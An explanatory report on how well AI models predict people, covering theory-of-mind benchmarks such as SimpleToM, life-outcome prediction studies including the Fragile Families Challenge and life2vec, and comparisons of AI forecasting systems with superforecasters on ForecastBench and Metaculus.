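| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
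| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score of 15% is far too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o must have been consistently using the wrong information, and its written reasoning shows how. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It reasoned from what it knew about the snake, although the neighbour could see only the toolbox.

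The question "Was that reasonable?" is arguably ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea to anyone who knows about the mould. This may explain some of the lowest scores, but it can't explain the errors about what Mary will do. Gu and colleagues also report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about Mary's awareness raised its score for behaviour from 67% to 97%, and for judgement from 25% to 84%. When the prompt combined the reminder with an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored over 93% on both questions, according to Ai2, the research institute where Gu's group developed the test. The models could evidently make the inference but often failed to do so unprompted, and in real use there may be nobody to remind them which belief matters.

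*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) found another inconsistency, which a reminder wouldn't obviously fix. GPT-4o's predictions of actions from mental states were unrelated to its inferences of mental states from actions. To be consistent, a model that predicts thirsty people will walk to a fountain should also infer that someone walking to one may be thirsty.

### How 2026 models score

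The gap between belief and behaviour persists in some newer models. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 891 of SimpleToM's questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, run with little time to reason, answered 49.7% correctly overall but only 31.0% of those about behaviour and judgement. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 67.0% and 55.4%. These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do with time to think, but a company would probably use fast, cheap models to simulate thousands of customers.

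Small open-weight models show the gap even more clearly. In Saxena, Janzen and Maaß's *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing the model an already answered question instead raised it slightly more, to 66.0%, but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Gu's group had measured 54.6% for judgement with a model of the same name, so SimpleToM scores seem to depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

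SimpleToM also has a weakness like the one that inflated Llama 2's score. The main character never knows the key fact, so the correct answer about awareness is always "no", and a model that always assumed ignorance would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, got 92% on the awareness question but only 22% on the behaviour question.

Chung and colleagues tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, on a fresh set of SimpleToM stories. Jev predicted behaviour correctly in 65% of them. Adding the question about the character's awareness to the prompt, without an answer, raised this to 80.5%, and adding Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. But adding "no" in every case gave exactly the same predictions as adding Jev's own answer. The gain could therefore have come from a constant hint that people are unaware of things, without any insight into the particular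 character.

Jev's confidence was also an unreliable guide to its accuracy. When it was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 35% of the time on SimpleToM and 2% of the time on ToMATO, another theory-of-mind test. Users would need to know which kind of question they were asking before relying on its confidence.

Averaging over many such tests doesn't solve these problems. GPT-3.5, from 2023, averaged 71.6% across the nine tests in Chung and colleagues' study, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 70.9%. GPT-3.5 is much weaker in most other respects, so the near-tie is probably due in large part to the tests and the limited time for reasoning. The questions are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

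Other recent tests show clearer progress. In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the place where the character believed the object was, even when the story included the object's real location. GPT-4o was far less reliable. FANToM tests models on conversations that people leave and rejoin. In 2023, GPT-4 answered every question correctly for one conversation in eight. On a sample of the same test in 2026, GPT-5.5 did so for about two in three, compared with about seven in eight for people.

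*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced questions about stories with a game. Two copies of a model receive different professions and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one might be a fisherman and the other a chef, with the words "boat", "oven", "salmon" and "house". If both know each other's profession, they should choose "salmon", which suits them both. If only the fisherman knows the other's profession, both should choose "oven", because the chef has no reason to think of fishing. If neither knows, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either profession.

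Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. When one player had more information than the other, most of the other 13 models chose it in only about 20% to 30% of games, often because they confused their own information with their partner's. Gemini did poorly when neither player had been told the other's profession, unless the prompt told it to consider what information its partner had. Rocca's group worked out the expected words by reasoning and had no human players, so we can't compare these scores with people's. The models also played with copies of themselves, which is easier in one respect than playing with a person because a copy has the same tendencies.

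A single model's performance can still be very uneven. *CoMMET* (2026) counts a story as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, solved 77% of the stories overall, but its score ranged from 5% to 100% depending on the mental state involved.

### Story characters and real people

Researchers designed false-belief tests for children, and a test that measures an ability in children may measure something else in an LLM. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its name suggests. It gives the example of a game in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but it didn't take turns when it played.

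Even if the tests measure theory of mind, they leave out most of what makes people hard to predict. The story provides the relevant facts, such as what Mary can see and what is in the can, whereas someone predicting a real shopper's behaviour has to find out what the shopper has noticed. Almost anyone in Mary's place would also do the same thing, so a model can predict that she will pay without knowing her personality, habits or budget. Gu's group kept only the 1,147 stories out of 3,600 for which three human annotators all accepted the details and the predicted behaviour. This makes the scoring fair but removes many situations in which people might reasonably differ.

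A model could therefore pass all of these tests and still predict individuals poorly. Understanding that people act on what they believe does little to help predict how their answers to the same question will differ, and the Columbia twins mostly missed those differences.

Reasoning perfectly about beliefs can make a model less like the people it is meant to imitate. GPT-5 scored near-perfectly on a test based on an earlier experiment with human participants. In that experiment, participants who knew where the object really was gave too much weight to that place when predicting where the character would look. Psychologists call this bias the curse of knowledge, and GPT-5 showed none of it. This makes GPT-5 more accurate, but a researcher using it to simulate human participants would miss the bias the experiment was designed to find.

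## Predicting what happens in people's lives

Mary's behavior at the supermarket depends mostly on what she can see, but whether she loses her job in the next six years depends on her health, her employer, the economy and many other things that a two-sentence story can't cover. Banks, courts and child-protection agencies still have to act on predictions about people's lives, and some now use machine learning to make them.

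The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study that has followed thousands of children from large American cities since their birth around 2000. The organisers gave competitors 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The data came from surveys of parents, teachers and children, and from home visits and tests of the children. Competitors had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades.

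The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families for teams to train models on, and withheld the rest. Teams could check their accuracy on one part of the withheld outcomes during the competition, but nobody, including the organisers, knew how well the models did on the other part until the end. This prevents teams from tuning a model to fit the answers used to judge it. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions.

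The score was R², the share of squared error a model removes compared with predicting the average for every family. A model that does no better than the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² of 160 teams |
|---|---|
| Material hardship, such as trouble paying bills | about 0.2 |
| School grades | 0.19 |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | about 0.05 |
| Eviction | about 0.05 |
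| Main carer's loss of a job | about 0.05 |
| Main carer's participation in job training | about 0.05 |

These scores are even weaker than they look, because R² is based on squared errors. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller.

The best submissions were also only slightly better than an ordinary regression using four variables chosen by an expert. These were the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. The regression did better than many of the other submissions. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them hardly helped. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were concentrated among the families who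 experienced these events.

Researchers had published more than 750 articles using the same data, and their findings can be valid even though the predictions were so poor. Most research of this kind compares groups, and a difference between two group averages can be real and well measured even if people within each group vary enormously.

Six outcomes are a small sample, and the organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain of the selected models over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

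A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Past values predict outcomes like these well. For height, a regression that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did as well as the selected model. Outcomes about parents were more predictable than outcomes about the teenagers (median R² of 0.11 versus 0.02). Scales that combine several answers were more predictable than single answers, because combining answers cancels some of the noise.

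### Data on a whole country

A few thousand families may be too few for machine learning to show what it can do. A Dutch competition, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), tested this by asking teams to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. In one part, 41 teams submitted 69 models based on a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. In the other, 12 teams used government registers covering all of the nearly 6 million Dutch residents aged 18 to 45, with records of income, jobs, housing and relatives that mostly go back to the mid-1990s.

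The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines two shares: how many of the people who had a child were picked by the model, and how many of the people it picked had a child. A perfect model scores 1.

| Prediction | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic model (age, partner, existing children and so on) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Whether and when people said they wanted a child | not in the registers | 0.64 |
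| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The best models predicted who would have a child far better than the demographic model did, so machine learning did help, but they still made many errors. Of every 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best register model predicted that about 175 would, of whom 96 did, and it missed the other 54 people who had a child. The best model using the survey was right about 91% of the people it predicted would have a child, but it still missed a third of those who did.

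People's stated plans predicted births better than decades of official records on millions of people. Only 38% of the survey models beat the regression that used those plans alone. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. When Sivak's group removed this difference, the best survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the best register model. The survey model also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people.

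Training on data from more people would probably not have improved the predictions much. The register model was trained on 4 million people but improved very little beyond about 100,000. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026), a summary of the challenge, concludes that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the modest results. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available, so the two sources contain somewhat different information.

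Predictions of how long people live show a similar pattern. Badolato and colleagues compared twelve statistical and machine learning models on a large survey of older Americans, using more than 150 predictors. *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026), a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, reports that machine learning was not significantly more accurate than older methods. All the models were fairly good at ranking people by risk of death but left most of the differences in lifespan unexplained. It is easy to tell that a sick man of 85 is more likely to die soon than a healthy woman of 60, but much harder to tell which of two similar 70-year-olds will live to 90.

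### The AI that "predicts death"

Claims about predicting rare events can mislead even when every number in them is correct. Suppose 1% of people will experience some event, and a test correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it flags 80 of the 100 who will experience the event, but it also flags 1,980 of the other 9,900. Only about 4% of the 2,060 people it flags will experience the event. Predicting that nobody will experience it would be right 99% of the time, compared with 80% for the test.

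The test has some value, because the people it flags are about 15 times as likely to experience the event as the people it clears. That may justify offering the people it flags a free check-up, but it is a poor reason to take away someone's children.

This arithmetic matters for life2vec, a Danish model that became famous in late 2023. *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), an announcement from the Technical University of Denmark, credited it with predicting "time of death with high accuracy". *LLMs As 'Crystal Ball'?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that one newspaper wrote of "eerily exact accuracy" and that Sune Lehmann, who led the research, spent his winter holiday correcting such stories. The model predicts whether a person will die within four years, not when they will die.

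In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) turned Danish records of jobs, income and hospital visits into sequences of symbols, with one short "sentence" per event. They first trained a model to fill in missing symbols, much as a language model learns to fill in missing words. They then trained it to distinguish people who died from people who survived, and reported an accuracy of 78.8%.

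The supplement to the published version, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), shows that this figure is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of deaths and the percentage of survivals that the model predicted correctly. Predicting that everyone survives scores 50% however many people die, because it gets none of the deaths and all of the survivals right. The group trained the model on about as many deaths as survivals, but tested it on a "semi-random subsample" of 100,000 people. The F1 they report for random guessing implies that about 8% of these people died. Perhaps one or two in a hundred Danes aged 35 to 65 die in four years, so the subsample probably contained extra deaths.

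The paper reports enough other scores to calculate how often the model was right about the people it flagged. The same is true for a second task, predicting who would leave Denmark.

| | Death | Emigration |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 73% |
| Share of the test sample to whom it happened | 8% | 3% |
| Share of these people the model flagged | 70% | 73% |
| Share of the others the model cleared | 88% | 73% |
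| Share of flagged people to whom it happened | 32% | 7% |

About two-thirds of the people whom life2vec expected to die were still alive after four years. In an ordinary population where 1% died in that time, only about 6% of the people it flagged would die. In the test sample, the model was correct for 87% of people, whereas predicting that everyone would survive would have been correct for 92%. A model meant to find people at risk can reasonably do worse on this measure, because it has to accept false alarms. But readers can't tell from "78.8% accurate" how many false alarms there are.

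life2vec did learn something from the records. A model that knew only age and sex had a balanced accuracy of 55.5%. However, an older type of neural network scored 77.8% with the same records, so most of the gain came from the data and only one point from the new design. Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who studies insurance risks, told Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* that actuaries give people a risk score instead of sorting them into dead and not dead. A score of this kind would also have been easier to interpret. Savcisens and colleagues do not recommend the model for practical use, and their supplement rules out using it to judge particular individuals.

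### Predicting who will reoffend

Some American courts already use risk scores when they decide about defendants. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared one such tool, COMPAS, with people recruited online. COMPAS correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years in about 65% of cases. The laypeople, who read a short description of each defendant, were right about 62% of the time individually and 67% of the time when the researchers pooled their answers. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as the pooled laypeople. (The participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do, so the comparison may flatter human judgement.)

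Even weak predictions can improve decisions if the people who now make those decisions predict worse. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that replacing judges with a machine learning model in bail decisions could cut the number of people in jail before trial by 40% without any increase in crime. Dressel and Farid's result supports using a short, public formula instead of a secret one, but it doesn't show that courts should go back to intuition.

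### Why lives are hard to predict

Lundberg's group wanted to know why the predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge had failed, so they interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many whose children had much better or worse grades than the most accurate model had predicted. They also split the error of any prediction into two parts:

average squared error = variation among people who look identical in the data + squared error in the model's estimate of those people's average

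Suppose two children have identical records, but one has a grade average of 2 and the other has a 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which is off by 1 each time, so the average squared error is 1. A model that predicts 3.5 for both is off by 1.5 and 0.5, so its average squared error is 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better model or more training cases could remove. No model using the same records can remove the remaining 1, which Lundberg's group call irreducible.

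The interviews revealed three sources of irreducible error, one of which is missing information. A girl called Lola had a grade average of 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. The study had no variable for the elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning when she was small and her mother was in trouble.

Poor measurement is another reason predictions fail. When Hennessey was nine, she was asked how close she felt to her mother and picked the lowest of four options, "not very close". Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the data did not distinguish her from other children who gave the same answer. Her grade average was 1.25, while the prediction was 2.71.

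Finally, events after the data end can affect the outcome. Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles went to school online. In the one term that the researchers measured, he did badly because he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

More data can therefore help or hurt, depending on the kind. Records on more people reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each person reduce irreducible error but make learning harder, because fewer people share any given combination of facts. Even if all 12,942 variables in the Challenge had been yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations of answers would have far outnumbered the people who have ever lived.

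"Irreducible" here means only that the error can't be reduced with a given set of variables, and a survey could have asked about Lola's neighbour. Sivak's group simulated births to find out how much error would remain with much better information. Their simulated people knew whether they wanted a child and acted on it consistently. The month in which a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth and whether contraception failed all depended on chance. A model with all the relevant facts about these people would make the best possible predictions, so its score is a ceiling much like the retest ceiling for survey answers.

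With a population like the one in the registers, this ideal model had an F1 of 0.96 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.88 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. For the survey, the range was 0.86 to 0.94. The real models scored 0.59 on the registers and 0.76 on the survey, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only a minor part of the register model's shortfall from a perfect score of 1. The simulation leaves out other kinds of chance, such as couples splitting up, falling ill, losing their jobs or changing their minds, so the best achievable score is probably lower. But some of what the simulation treats as chance might be predictable with genetic or medical data.

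Deaths have the same mixture of causes. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the life2vec model had rated them among the least likely to die. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Better medical data might have revealed the cancers in time, but it probably wouldn't have helped predict the accidents.

### Could better AI break through?

A more capable model using the same data can reduce only the learning error, and several findings suggest that little of it is left. In both competitions, very different methods scored similarly, and combining them didn't help. The five best Dutch register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. If a better method could easily have found these people, at least one of the five would probably have found some of them.

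This argument isn't conclusive, because the methods may share a weakness. Most of them work on tables of numbers, which lose much of the order and meaning of events in a life. LLMs might do better because their training text covers such things as what an apprenticeship usually leads to. Tests so far have had mixed results.

In the Dutch competition, a fine-tuned LLM and a version of life2vec both scored 0.57, slightly below the best model, which used decision trees and scored 0.59. For *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an LLM on "books of life", text summaries of the records of 6 million Dutch people. It predicted births better than a simple demographic model. It improved when they added a tree-based model's predictions to the text, which suggests that the LLM had missed some of what the older method found in the same records.

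LLMs have done better at predicting what comes next in a person's life. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) found that fine-tuned LLMs predicted workers' next jobs more accurately than alternatives including traditional economic models and an earlier AI model built for the purpose. In *LifeSentence* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. The task was to predict the next event in a person's history, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, and the person's age at the time.

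| Model | Right event | Right event and right age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

LifeSentence's 35.3% is about 2.4 times the best rivals' 15.0%, not three times as the abstract claims. Almost all of the gain is in timing, since LifeSentence was only 3.4 percentage points better at predicting which event would come next. When the next event was death, it predicted this in 29.8% of cases, compared with 10.3% for the decision trees. This is real progress, and it is evidence that older methods had not extracted everything from such data. But the next event is often easy to guess. For example, someone who starts military service will nearly always end it next. The Fragile Families teams, by contrast, had to predict six years ahead.

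None of these results comes from the strongest LLMs of late 2026. The Dutch competition closed in October 2024, and Cantrell's group used only standard machine learning. They say it is an open question how well newer methods would predict their 484 outcomes. Rerunning the Dutch task with current models would be especially informative, because the results could be compared with the best earlier score and an existing estimate of the highest achievable score.

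AI could also help by collecting better information. An AI interviewer like the one Park's group used could have asked Hennessey what she meant by "not very close". But Lundberg's group spent hours talking to families and did not find a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Different things mattered in each family, and some of them hadn't happened yet when the children were nine. Lehmann similarly says that models such as his own "can't find stuff that's not in the data."

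Shorter-term predictions are more promising. Social services often need to know what will happen in the next few weeks or months, which leaves less time for events such as a death in the family or a move to the basement. But a model in real use also has to predict a later period than the one it was trained on, and a recession or a new law may have changed the patterns by then. Cantrell and colleagues did not face this problem because they trained and tested on children of the same age in the same years, so their results are optimistic in that respect.

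An agency must also ask how much a better prediction would help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which a single variable, or information about the district alone, predicted nearly as well as complex models. It also cites theoretical work by Juan Perdomo showing that when a programme can help only a small share of the people who need it, paying for more places usually does more good than choosing more accurately who gets the existing ones.

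## Forecasting political and social events

Someone who forecasts an election or a ceasefire has two advantages over someone who forecasts a child's school grades six years ahead. News about the event keeps arriving until the forecast is due, and most questions in forecasting contests are settled within months. AI forecasters search the web for that news. In the main contests, they were clearly behind the best humans in 2024 and roughly level with them in 2026.

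### How an AI forecaster works

An LLM's training data end before the events it has to forecast, so developers build a program around it that finds current information and combines several estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how a leading system, made by Cassi AI, does this. Suppose the question is whether a country's coalition government will collapse before the end of June.

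1. An LLM splits the question into smaller ones, such as how large the government's majority is and how often similar coalitions have collapsed, and writes search queries for them.
2. The program runs the searches and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models each read the remaining material and estimate the probability.
4. Another LLM examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

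The forecasting website Metaculus runs simpler bots to compare LLMs with one another. Each bot searches the news once, then combines five forecasts from its LLM. Before giving a probability, the LLM must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each outcome could happen. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This is useful advice, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved as "no".

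Many developers also correct the final number with a method called Platt scaling. They compare the system's past forecasts with what happened and fit two numbers, a and b, in the formula

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

If the system's forecasts have been too close to 50%, b is above 1. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own analyses and other research, reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

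A bot's accuracy depends heavily on the program around its LLM. In autumn 2025, according to the same review, the five best bots with elaborate programs scored 5 to 11 points per question more than a plain bot with the same LLM, about the gain from nine months of progress in LLMs. Search matters even more. When the developers of one system, AIA Forecaster, switched off its search in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times as high.

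Searching lets an AI use sources that few human forecasters would have time to read. De Neufville writes that Preseen's system interpreted election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDF files. But these programs also make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. Some bots have mistaken an open question for a settled one and given a near-certain forecast, and one developer lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units.

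AI forecasts are also cheap. The best bots in the autumn 2025 tournament typically spent about $1.40 per question, while Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. In a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), an official at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said that human forecasters would need months to make a first forecast on all of RAND's questions, before starting on regular updates. An AI that only matched the best humans' accuracy would therefore still be a large improvement for most users.

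### ForecastBench's questions and scores

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent average, and another whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming record.

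The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Examples are whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date, and whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. On the main leaderboard, forecasters see the value of the data series or the market's own probability, usually from about ten days earlier.

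Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error:

adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − market price's squared error

Suppose Ann gives 70% to an event that the market puts at 60%, and Ben gives 90% to a different event that the market puts at 95%. Both events happen. Ben's Brier score is much better than Ann's (0.01 against 0.09), but his question was easier. The market scored 0.16 on Ann's question and 0.0025 on Ben's, so Ann beat the market by 0.07 and Ben trailed it by 0.0075.

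For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute assumes that each squared error is the sum of a number for the forecaster's accuracy, a number for the question's difficulty, and chance. It estimates all these numbers together from everyone's forecasts. It can then compare two forecasters who have no questions in common, provided that they are linked through questions shared with other forecasters. For example, GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters, so the institute compares them using models that share questions with each.

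The institute then adds an average difficulty back so the result looks like a Brier score again. Since March 2026, it has also converted the result to a "Brier Index", on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

### From a clear human lead to near parity

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and finished ahead of every LLM. The median forecast of ordinary members of the public also beat all the LLMs. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd place, but the superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best LLM. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower.

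In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters, a few months earlier than its central projection. It tested whether each system's overall score was distinguishable from the superforecasters' score. The p-value is the probability that the superforecasters would lead by at least as much as they did if they and the AI system were equally accurate.

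| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, and none of these p-values comes close. But a test can miss a real lead. If the superforecasters were slightly better than Google DeepMind's system, a p-value of 0.14 would be unsurprising. The evidence for parity is therefore good for Cassi and weaker for the others.

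Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, as did an anonymous entry. No AI had done so before. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 entries were ahead on a preliminary leaderboard by July. The institute listed several caveats, including that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical method linking old and new questions becomes less reliable with time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

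It also announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Alexander talked to people at the institute before writing about AI forecasting on 19 November, and he still cited the July comparison.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus has fresher human forecasts. It regularly gives some of the questions in its bot tournaments to a team of professional forecasters chosen for their past accuracy. In early 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts or discussion. Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten that had done best on other questions, and used each team's median forecast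 on yes-or-no questions.

The score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 75%, and it happens, the bots score −22. We can convert an average score back into a ratio of how much more probability the professionals typically gave to the actual outcome.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Professionals' extra probability |
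|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The bots didn't visibly narrow the gap with the professionals for a year, and then they almost caught up. For the latest result, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart 93.5% of the time. But a small gap in one tournament doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The reported numbers imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could still be moderately better.

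A single question can change these averages a lot. If a bot team gives an event a 0.1% chance, the professionals give it 5%, and it happens, the bots lose 391 points, which lowers their average over 99 questions by almost 4 points. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions but led only narrowly overall, because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

The professionals look stronger as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring 2026, and four of the ten did so in summer. Luck should favour the bots in this ranking, since there were 274 of them in summer and only ten professionals. But the professionals could read one another's forecasts, so their individual scores partly reflect the group's judgement. The ranking therefore suggests that the best humans working together can still add something to what any single bot offers, but not that one person working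 alone would beat every bot.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. In summer 2025, a system from the company Mantic came eighth of 549, the first bot to finish in the top ten. Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons, warned at the time that the Cup had only 60 questions and that most contestants were amateurs. A Preseen system came third in spring 2026. In September 2026, Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won the summer Cup.

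A high rank in the Cup means less than the number of contestants suggests. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. But only 54 contestants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them. Winning is still impressive, because some of those 54 are very good forecasters. Despite his work with Preseen, de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches rather than stringent head-to-head contests.

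### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the institute's announcement, argues that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone and had little chance to revise their forecasts. Earlier experiments showed that superforecasters do better in teams.

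ForecastBench's adjusted score on market questions compares the superforecasters with market prices from 2024 and Cassi with market prices from 2026. The comparison is accurate only if markets were equally hard to beat in both years. The score underrates Cassi if traders have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, and overrates it if the newer markets are less accurate.

However, the human score has the advantage of combining several people's forecasts. Responding to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results, a reader pointed out that they compared a single LLM with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, a harder standard than one superforecaster. Good Judgment says that about eight superforecasters answered each question on average, while its clients typically get at least 16. The reader's objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because systems like Cassi's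 also combine several forecasts.

Metaculus's tests avoid most of these problems, since the professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same week and discuss them. In July, Good Judgment correctly noted that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest to date "by a large margin". Metaculus then published its spring results in September and its summer results in December, and the margin has almost disappeared. Neither contest measures well how forecasters revise their views over weeks or months, which Good Judgment considers essential to how superforecasters work.

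A new round of ForecastBench would show whether superforecasters have improved since 2024, but it may not show what people can do unaided, because forecasters now routinely use LLMs for research. Metaculus's review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

Good Judgment's other main objection, made in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), is to the questions. Good Judgment argues that dataset questions suit AI because they come with plenty of historical data. Developers also now know which data series the institute uses and can prepare for them. Even some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, depend mostly on looking up statistics. Good Judgment's clients, by contrast, tend to ask about new situations with little data.

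Metaculus's spring results fit this argument, but only weakly. The bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number (by 3.5 points) and worse on yes-or-no questions (by 2.5), and Metaculus warns that these samples are small. If someone just needs forecasts of inflation or casualty counts, it doesn't matter that the AI's accuracy comes from reading more data. The objection matters when someone takes a good score on such questions as evidence that AI can forecast, say, an unprecedented constitutional crisis.

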